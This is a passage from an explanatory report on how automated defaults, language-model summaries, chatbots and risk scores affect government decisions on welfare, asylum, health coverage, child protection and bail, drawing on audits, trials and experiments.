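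This second report also criticised an earlier default in the same system. When an employment service records a failure by someone in the penalty zone, the software suspends the payment at once, whereas people outside that zone first have five business days to respond. Services Australia investigated 18,170 of these recorded failures between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27 percent after talking to the person. In about a fifth of the rejected cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In about another fifth, the person had mixed up their requirements, for example by arriving on the wrong date.

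These people had the evidence, but nobody had obtained it before their payments stopped. Anderson recommended giving them the same five days as everyone else. DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations as far as they applied to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). Services Australia didn't accept the five-day recommendation, saying that DEWR sets suspension policy.

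### When nobody replies for four weeks

A much larger group lost payments without reaching the penalty zone. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* sets out the process. After a missed requirement, the person has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage. If they do neither, DEWR suspends the payment and tells them how to "reconnect", such as by phoning their employment service. Reconnecting within four weeks restores the payment in full. Otherwise, the government may cancel it.

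From December 2020, the software wrongly counted those four weeks from the notice about the original failure instead of the later notice about reconnecting, which gave people about two days less. DEWR found the error in September 2024 and stopped the cancellations. According to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), more than 80,000 people's payments had ended this way in a single year, if each cancellation affected a different person. Economic Justice Australia, a group of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally.

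Many of the 310,000 people may not have lost money they needed. DEWR says it contacted people up to four times over roughly four weeks, and that a large majority of those who didn't reconnect reported having a job three months later (DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*). This is a reasonable point, because someone who has started work has little reason to phone an employment service. But people who had a job three months later may still have been unable to pay rent in the month their benefit stopped, and the minority without work may have been the people least able to respond.

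The cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026, with corrected dates and clearer notices. Welfare groups objected that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. A right to correct a mistake by phone may be of very little use to someone with prepaid credit or a shift to get to.

Other penalties remain paused, including the one that affected the 964. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan says the government has committed to human involvement in key parts of these decisions, and expects them to resume in early 2027. According to DEWR, the Digital Protections Framework is still a draft, more than four years after Parliament required it.

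### What a fraud flag did to Dutch parents

Dutch parents receive a childcare benefit in advance and settle the final amount later. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for risk of error or fraud. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation for the scores. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

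A high score is only a reason to look more closely, but Amnesty found that the authority suspended the benefits of parents the system selected and subjected them to hostile investigations. Parents could therefore lose their childcare money, and perhaps the ability to go to work, before anyone had established that something was wrong. They then had to prove they were entitled to the benefit. For years, a parent who couldn't show they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could have to repay the entire benefit, even if the missing amount was small.

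The model's bias affected who came under suspicion, but it didn't determine the consequences for them. The authority could have kept paying them while it investigated, or asked them to repay only the amount in doubt. It also treated people harshly when the model had not scored them. In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency. The Dutch government resigned over the wider affair in January 2021.

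### Enrolment and renewal without a form

The same kinds of data matching can also give people benefits they would otherwise miss. Massachusetts used to enrol people automatically in free health insurance if they had applied and qualified but hadn't chosen a plan. In 2010 it stopped, so anyone who did nothing stayed uninsured. Shepard and Wagner found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* that enrolment fell by 33 percent. The people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. All of them had shown some interest in being insured by completing an application, which was a much bigger step than choosing a plan.

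Filling in a form for someone can also help. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012), staff at an American tax preparation company used families' tax returns to complete much of the application for student aid, asked the remaining questions and offered to submit it. Among high-school seniors, the share who completed two years of college within three years rose from 28 to 36 percent. A group given only information about the aid they could get showed no clear improvement. The form seems to have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of information, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from the prefilled answers and how much from having a person there.

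States renewing coverage under Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, must first check whether data they already hold show that a person still qualifies. If so, the state renews the coverage without the person doing anything. If not, it generally sends a form with the known answers filled in, and coverage ends if the person doesn't return it.

States used this process for millions of people after April 2023, when a pandemic rule that had kept people enrolled expired. By September 2024, states had renewed more than 56 million people and removed more than 25 million, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. About three in five renewals were automatic. Of the people removed, 69 percent lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as not returning a form. Some had moved or found other insurance, but the states hadn't determined that they were ineligible.

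### How a programming error stopped automatic renewals

In August 2023, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid warned states that some of their automatic renewal systems were wrongly checking the eligibility of the household as a whole instead of each person separately. The difference matters because children can usually qualify at higher family incomes than their parents.

Suppose a mother's pay rises above the limit for adults but stays well below the limit for her son. The state's data show that her son still qualifies, so the state should renew his coverage automatically. With the error, the system sends the family a form because the mother's coverage can't be renewed. If she throws the form away because she knows she earns too much, her son loses his insurance too.

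About 30 states reported the problem, and the federal agency said nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. The children's parents had acted no differently from parents whose children kept their insurance, but the software had moved their children from a default that renewed coverage to one that ended it.

### Choosing what silence should mean

The cut-off reasoning from bail also applies when a recipient doesn't reply. Suppose that wrongly stopping a benefit does five times as much harm as wrongly paying it for another month. Stopping is the better default only if more than 83 percent of silent recipients no longer qualify. If 80 percent have found jobs, the agency should keep paying while it tries to reach them. If the harm is only twice as great, the threshold falls to 67 percent, and stopping is better for the same group. DEWR's employment data help to estimate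 how many no longer qualify but, as with bail, can't show how much worse one error is than the other.

A wrongful cancellation can take most of one person's income, while an unnecessary renewal costs the public a little. But automatic renewal can also harm recipients if the agency later demands the money back. Robodebt's stated purpose was to recover overpayments, and Dutch parents owed large sums because the state had paid them in advance. Automatic renewal protects people only if they can rely on keeping what they received in good faith.

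Back pay reverses a suspension in the agency's accounts, but it doesn't undo an eviction or the interest a claimant owes on a loan. Notice also matters more when the default is harmful. Someone who misses a letter about a suspension may not find out until their bank account is empty, whereas someone automatically insured stays insured even if they miss the letter.

How much effort a correction takes depends partly on who has to find the people affected. In the Medicaid case, the federal agency told states to restore coverage to the people their systems had wrongly removed. DEWR is inviting the Australians whose four weeks ran from the wrong date to apply for compensation, which it may refuse. Their losses are harder to establish than a gap in insurance, particularly if they had already found work. But people who don't respond will again get nothing by default, even though the error was in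 the government's own software.

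## Summaries, chatbots and explanations written by AI

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can influence an official without scoring a case or recommending a decision. Suppose an asylum seeker says in her interview, on page 31 of the transcript, that the police came to her brother's house. A model that condenses the interview to one page may leave this out, put it after three paragraphs about her journey, or write that she "claims" it happened. An official who relies on that page will see a weaker case.

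A summary is a default because the official relies on it unless they go back to the transcript. It can also be harder to reject than a recommendation. An official can read the file and disagree with a recommendation to refuse, but they can't know whether a summary omits something without reading the full text, which the summary was meant to spare them. A draft letter is also a default, since keeping its wording takes no effort.

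### Women's and men's care records

Social workers in England write descriptions of older people's needs, which can affect how much care a council provides and how soon. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether language models summarise these descriptions differently for women and men. Rickman took 617 descriptions from a London council and made a copy of each with the person's gender switched, leaving out any that would no longer make sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Since each pair was otherwise identical, any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model.

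Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma, also from 2024, used about 5 percent more words about physical health and 8 percent more about mental health for men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Two older models, BART and T5, also showed some differences.

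Rickman found that the models invented only 18 medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the main problem was omission. This makes the bias hard to catch, because someone checking the woman's summary against her record would find that she did have health complications. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many pairs. Rickman didn't test whether care managers would give the women less help, but vaguer descriptions seem likely to have that effect sometimes. Newer versions of either model could behave differently, so a council would need to test the one it plans to use.

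### Progress notes in child welfare

A summary can also mislead when it is based on an outdated idea of what matters. A large Canadian child welfare agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency to test whether a language model could track families' progress. Each family has a plan listing activities, such as attending treatment or working with a mediator, and caseworkers write notes on their visits and calls. The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 that runs offline, which kept the records private. The model summarised each note, then gave a yes or no answer on whether the summary showed progress on an activity. One of the researchers read the same 6,031 notes, from 100 families, and labelled them by hand.

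| Length of case | Agreement with the human label | Irrelevant notes marked as progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 38% |

The model missed 13 to 15 percent of the relevant notes, whatever the length of the case. False alarms were more common in longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. In those cases, new problems often disrupted the plan. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer visit the child. The model tended to count any mention of "support" or "safety" as progress, so a manager relying on its labels might think a family was doing well when its situation was getting worse.

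A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but some of the disagreements had no clear answer. One plan called for a mediator to help separated parents agree on custody, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating instead. The agency's own staff saw reasons for and against counting this as progress. Moon and colleagues think such tools could help workers explore large files and notice when a case departs from its plan, but shouldn't be used to judge progress.

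### The Home Office's asylum tools

The British Home Office piloted two language-model tools in 2024. One summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with interview summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. This was a 32 percent saving, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case.

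Technical specialists checked all the summaries before officials saw them and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Later quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison group had only 95 cases, and because specialists had already screened the summaries, the checks can't show what happens if faulty ones reach officials. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the campaign group Foxglove wants the department to halt the rollout until it explains how it will deal with such errors.

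Of the 26 officials who answered a survey about the summaries, 77 percent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23 percent were not fully confident in them. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said they saved little time as a result. The search tool did provide references, and users said it gave enough information for 82 percent of queries, though only 54 percent of users wanted to keep using it.

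None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, and the Home Office says the summary doesn't replace any stage of the process. But an official who spends a third less time on the transcript presumably gets some of their understanding from the summary. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, both tools "create new text" for the official instead of just organising the sources. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that the risk of misinterpretation is greater when the applicant's first language isn't English.

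A minister told Parliament that the search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers by November 2025 and that the department planned to roll out the summaries fully in the new year (Norris (2025), in *Asylum*). Asked in April 2026 how the department was monitoring early use of both tools, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. That rules out automatic refusals, but an official could still refuse a claim partly because of a poor summary.

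### What happens when a chatbot is wrong

Questions about benefit rules often have a single right answer, unlike most summaries, so it is easier to measure how a chatbot affects the people using it. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, studied caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. These caseworkers don't decide who qualifies, but if they give a client a wrong answer, the client may fail to report income or never apply.

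The researchers wrote 770 multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4, basing them on common errors in real SNAP cases. At least two experts verified each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer depends on the client's age and disability status. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 questions from this set. The researchers randomly chose 31 of them to work unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared both correct and incorrect suggestions, so they could set each caseworker's chatbot to one of ten accuracy levels, from 53 to 100 percent.

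Unaided caseworkers got 49 percent right. With a chatbot that was 53 to 73 percent accurate, the average was 57 percent. It rose to 73 percent with chatbots of 80 to 93 percent accuracy, but only to 76 percent with those of 96 to 100 percent. To see what a wrong suggestion does, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had one:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
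|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% right | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 45. A chatbot therefore has to be right more than about 81 percent of the time on such questions to help on average. On hard questions, the threshold is only 17 percent, because caseworkers know less to begin with, so wrong suggestions do less harm and correct ones help more. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 81 percent figure is rough. Still, an agency could reasonably offer a chatbot for unfamiliar rules but not for everyday ones.

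The calculation assumes that caseworkers don't become more sceptical of a bad chatbot, and in this experiment they didn't. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. Years of experience made little difference. Gosciak and colleagues studied caseworkers partly because trained people can stop wrong answers from reaching clients, but these results suggest they often won't. Claimants who ask a chatbot directly may well catch even fewer errors.

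Even when every chatbot suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues consider caseworkers' failure to use good advice a bigger problem than the harm from wrong advice. They are right about average scores, but encouraging caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. Those mistakes may be worse than ordinary human ones because a chatbot that gets a rule wrong could misinform everyone who asks, not just one caseworker's clients.

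The experiment also differed from real use. Experts picked the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones, which probably exaggerated both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. The chatbot that inspired the study, made by the company Nava, scored 85 percent on the multiple-choice questions but 76 percent when it answered the same questions in its own words.

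### Reasons written before and after a decision

Agencies can also use language models to write the letters that explain decisions. Some explanations describe what led to the outcome. For instance, software using Kentucky's points table could list the points each fact added to a defendant's score, so the defendant could see how the score would change without a pending case.

Other explanations are plausible accounts written after the decision. Suppose an official refuses an application because of a vague doubt, then asks a language model to draft the letter. The model can produce fluent reasons that fit the file and the rules, and they may be good reasons, but they aren't why the official refused. An applicant with a legal right to an explanation could disprove them all without addressing the doubt that led to the refusal.

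When a model generates an explanation of its own answer, it does so in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. One way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it mentions and run the case again. If the stated reason for a refusal is a missing payslip, adding the payslip should change the outcome, unless another reason was enough for refusal on its own.

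A Canadian case shows why an assurance that AI only assisted with a decision may mean little. Powell (2026) reports that in February 2026 the immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist working at McMaster University, saying that her job duties didn't match. Her lawyer said that AI had "hallucinated" the job description. A notice in the letter acknowledged that generative AI had supported the processing, but said that an officer had verified the content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision (Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, quoting the Toronto Star). The lawyer's account is unproven, and an officer could instead have confused two files. But if AI did supply the wrong duties, an officer who believed them would have had good reason to refuse her application, even without a recommendation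 from the AI.

Convincing reasons can make bad advice easier to accept. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* cites research by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations led people to trust harmful models. The SNAP experiment is consistent with this, since the researchers asked the model for a rationale with each answer. But no group saw the answers without the accompanying text, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed to the damage.

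There is less evidence about which explanations help people catch errors. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker can check the answer against it. That seems the most promising option, but they note that earlier research found only that citations raise trust. They are still testing whether citations improve accuracy. They are less hopeful about warnings, which have little evidence to support them and may also make people distrust correct answers. Confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. A quotation helps only if the caseworker has time to read it, and 37 percent of the participants failed a test of whether they were reading carefully.

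### How a writing assistant changes the writer's view

An official who edits a model's draft is writing with the model, which may affect the official's beliefs as well as the letter. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

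People whose AI writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because although the fastest writers shifted most towards the assistant's view, those who spent four to six minutes on the post also shifted, and participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone.

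Most people who used the assistant didn't notice that its suggestions were slanted. Even among those whose own opinion the suggestions contradicted, only 30 percent noticed. People seem to be poor judges of this kind of influence, which is a reason to give little weight to the asylum officials' belief that summaries hadn't influenced them.

A follow-up with 2,582 people found the effect again. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, also found that the assistant changed opinions more than similar material presented as static text, and that warning people about the bias didn't help. The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.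 *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study, offers a possible reason. Each suggestion draws the writer's attention and makes them decide whether they agree, so even a rejected suggestion affects what they think about next.

These results are fairly convincing, although several of the same researchers ran both sets of experiments. The assistants were deliberately one-sided. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the change lasts. The participants were giving opinions on public issues, whereas officials write about individual people.

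In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people write evaluations of two candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. When the AI assistant suggested stereotypically male words for Jennifer, such as "analytical", participants rated her as more competent, chose her as leader and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. The suggested words changed these decisions even though her résumé stayed the same. We would worry about the same effect in a caseworker's report on a claimant.

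In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues asked 123 students to write career plans for people whose biographies differed only in name and gender. They measured the share of sentences that presented the person as independent or ambitious. Without AI, that share was 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. A gender-biased assistant widened the gap to 24 points, almost entirely by lowering the share for women. With a neutral assistant, the gap was 3 points. Each group had only about 20 essays, so it is uncertain whether the neutral assistant was better than no assistant, but the result suggests that a carefully designed assistant might sometimes make officials' writing fairer.

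### Draft rulings in Nevada

In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was introducing a Google tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The agency holds hearings by video and gives the transcript to the software, which compares it with earlier cases and the law and writes a recommended decision (Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025)). The tool is meant to produce in five minutes a ruling that can take a person several hours.

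Nevada's 2024 contract for AI in unemployment appeals required a 90 percent success rate, and tests on old appeals revealed errors that delayed the launch. Two state workers verify each draft before an appeals referee signs it, according to Ground News' *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. If a reviewer disagrees with a draft, staff revise it and the agency investigates what went wrong (TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive*).

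Testing on old cases and delaying the launch because of the results is more than Australia's aged care department appears to have done with its final algorithm. But if "success" means a correct ruling, a 90 percent rate still leaves one wrong draft in ten for people to catch. Two reviewers who start from the same draft may miss the same error. If the five minutes include their work, they can't be rereading the hearing transcript. They would be checking whether the ruling is internally consistent, and could easily approve one that omits the claimant's best evidence.

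The referee may be better able to notice, especially if they conducted the hearing and remember it. The agency could make more use of that memory by having the referee record a provisional decision and the main reasons for it before opening the draft.

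## When officials follow the advice and when they do not

Officials often override the advice of decision-support tools, sometimes because they have information the software lacks and sometimes for worse reasons. Most studies of officials at work don't support the prediction, often made by critics of these tools, that officials will approve whatever the software proposes. But a tool that officials often override can still have a lot of influence, as Kentucky's bail decisions showed.

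Suppose a teacher reports a boy with bruises to a child protection agency, and the agency's software rates his risk at 3 out of 20. A worker who closes the case because of the low score, despite the bruises, shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another worker might accept a low score for a middle-class family but doubt the same score for a poor one. This is *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A worker who ignores every score shows *algorithm aversion*. Another might investigate because the software had no information about the bruises, and so correct its mistake. The agency's records would show an override in both of the last two cases, though only the second worker had a good reason.

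### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias appears most clearly when people have little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave them unfamiliar problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave professionals tasks close to their own work found much weaker bias or none.

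*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI gave wrong advice on an easy item, the public followed it about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent. The cadets differ from the public in many ways, so it is unclear why they followed the wrong advice less often.

The effort needed to override advice also affects whether people follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An agency that makes its officials type a reason for each override should probably expect them to correct fewer mistakes too.

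Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people making a public decision defer to an algorithm more than to human experts. They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the scores or the evaluations. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

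| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 other citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the two sources about equally, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less. This is good evidence that people don't defer to a score just because a machine produced it, but weaker evidence that officials resist bad advice in general. The experiment put the conflicting evaluation beside the score, whereas an official at work may have to search a long file to find a reason for doubt. Every participant also saw a score, so the results can't show how people would have chosen without one.

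### Does advice give cover to prejudice?

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 percent dismissed her when she had a typical Dutch name and 12.3 percent when she had a Moroccan one. Participants were apparently more willing to believe a low score when it matched a stereotype.

The finding is fairly fragile, because it is statistically significant only on a test for a difference in the predicted direction. The gap also came mostly from the consultants' scores, where dismissals rose from 6.2 to 12.9 percent, compared with 10.6 to 11.6 percent for the algorithm's scores. The contrast between those two gaps could be due to chance, but the experiment gives little reason to think that an algorithm's advice makes prejudice easier to excuse than a consultant's does.

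The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the low-scoring teacher less often when she had a Moroccan name (5 percent) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3 percent). They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and a third of them mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the affair had made them alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade, and officials in countries without such a scandal may not have it.

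Officials can also be selective without being prejudiced. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This is partly reasonable, since two assessments that agree are more likely to be right than either alone. But an official who trusts only advice that confirms their view will rarely learn from the tool that they have made a mistake.

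### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI from discriminating. The researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. This task resembled many public decisions, though the participants were not civil servants.

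Some professionals decided alone, and others saw grades from one of two AIs. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" one used both, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the second group which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs about equally often, but neither very often. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

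But the generic AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. People can therefore reject a discriminatory AI's advice very often and still pass on some of its bias, even after a warning. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the AI seems to have added its bias to theirs without making theirs stronger.

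In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An agency that tells its officials only that they are free to disagree also leaves them without that guidance.

### When a child protection tool showed the wrong scores

Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from American child protection agencies. When someone reports possible abuse, staff have minutes to decide whether to investigate the family or close the report. Several agencies show them a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates mainly from the family's past contact with the authorities.

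Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced such a tool in August 2016 and later found that a fault had distorted some of the scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, as if events in a family's history had never happened. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used the fault to study whether staff followed wrong scores. It compared 12,680 referrals from before the launch with 10,946 from after it.

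Staff used the tool when deciding which referrals to investigate. Before the launch, they investigated 65 percent of the referrals that the model rated as highest risk and 61 percent of the rest. Afterwards, those shares were 77 percent and 49 percent.

Staff didn't follow the tool blindly, though. When the fault made a score too low, they were more likely to investigate than they were for families with the same correct score and no fault. These investigations also led to services for the family more often, which suggests that staff were right not to rely on the score alone. They could still open the original records, and many had learned to read them before the tool existed.

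A wrong warning flag may have been harder to ignore than a wrong score. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool flagged the referral, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. When the flag appeared by mistake, staff seem to have investigated more often, and fewer of those investigations led to services. There were only 41 such cases, so this may be chance. But we would expect it if staff follow advice more when deviating from it is harder, because they could disregard a wrong score without approval.

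The errors were not random, because missing history would lower the score most for families with a lot of recorded history. Staff may have investigated these families because they really were at higher risk. The study therefore shows that staff used information besides the score, but it can't show how many random errors they would have caught.

### Trials in other child protection agencies

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 children over 17 months in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and could see a risk score for a random half of families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose score the team could see, although the agency did not investigate more families overall.

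The teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of cases, but they did not achieve this result by following it, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Notes from their meetings suggest that because the score summed up the family's history, they could spend more of the discussion on what had changed and whether a visit would help. For example, a family with a long record might score 19 but gain little from another visit if a social worker already sees them every week.

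The injury result is encouraging, but the evidence is not very strong. The combined measure of harm, which also includes problems such as drug exposure and preventable emergency visits, only just reached statistical significance.

In a second trial, in Northampton County, outcomes moved in the same direction as in the first, but staff achieved them differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 referrals, this time for supervisors deciding which investigations needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though part of the fall could be because some children no longer lived with the family that people had been reporting.

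Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found a smaller and less certain effect in another western county, where teams that met in the morning could use the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. The main estimates use only 6,845 of about 130,000 observations. Teams that used the score investigated children in the low and medium risk categories 9 to 15 percentage points less often, depending on the statistical model, and treated the other categories about the same. The effects faded even as more teams consulted the score. Staff may have learned from the score, or they may have looked at it without changing their decisions.

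This study deserves less weight than the two trials. Its abstract describes comparing morning and afternoon teams before and after the launch, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The morning and afternoon teams also handled somewhat different cases. Vaithianathan has also helped develop tools of this kind, though that is no reason to expect the study to find small effects.

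The study also found that children whose risk fell just inside the "very high" category, which the tool shows in red, were more likely to face an investigation than children just below it, in orange. The agency had attached no recommendation to either colour. At the boundary between "very low" and "low", however, the higher category led to fewer investigations, so some of these differences may be noise.

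### What staff said when they saw the score

Records of decisions don't show what officials were thinking. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) got closer to their thinking by transcribing 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county gave a random subset of the teams access to a risk score, which they looked at after discussing the report and forming a view.

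The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores useless. This makes some sense, since the team had to choose between investigating and closing the report, and a 12 doesn't clearly favour either.

When an extreme score matched the team's view, the workers took it as reassurance and moved on. They never questioned a score that matched their view. When a score conflicted with it, they usually explained the score away by saying the tool gave too much weight to old reports or to a parent's drinking, or couldn't know the family was already getting help. Only two decisions changed after the team saw the score. In both, a high score (16 in one, 20 in the other) led the team to have someone look into a report it had meant to close. Across the sample, scores and decisions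 were not significantly linked.

The workers' objections were often sound, because the tool did ignore the current report. But the workers raised them only when they disliked the score. A team that had wrongly decided to close a case and then saw a low score would have taken the score as confirmation.

Snow interviewed officials elsewhere for *From satisficing to artificing* and similarly found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it and few deferred to it. Like the asylum officials' accounts of their AI summaries, these interviews are weak evidence of how much the tool affected decisions.

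### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Many overrides make decisions worse. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of bail hearings in an American city between 2016 and 2020. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could overrule. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm alone would have.

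To measure this, the researchers kept each judge's release rate fixed, so that a lenient judge would not look worse than a strict one just for taking more risks. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 70 to release, and compared that with the actual misconduct of the people the judge released. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the estimate for the algorithm's choices, or 24 more cases for every 1,000 people released.

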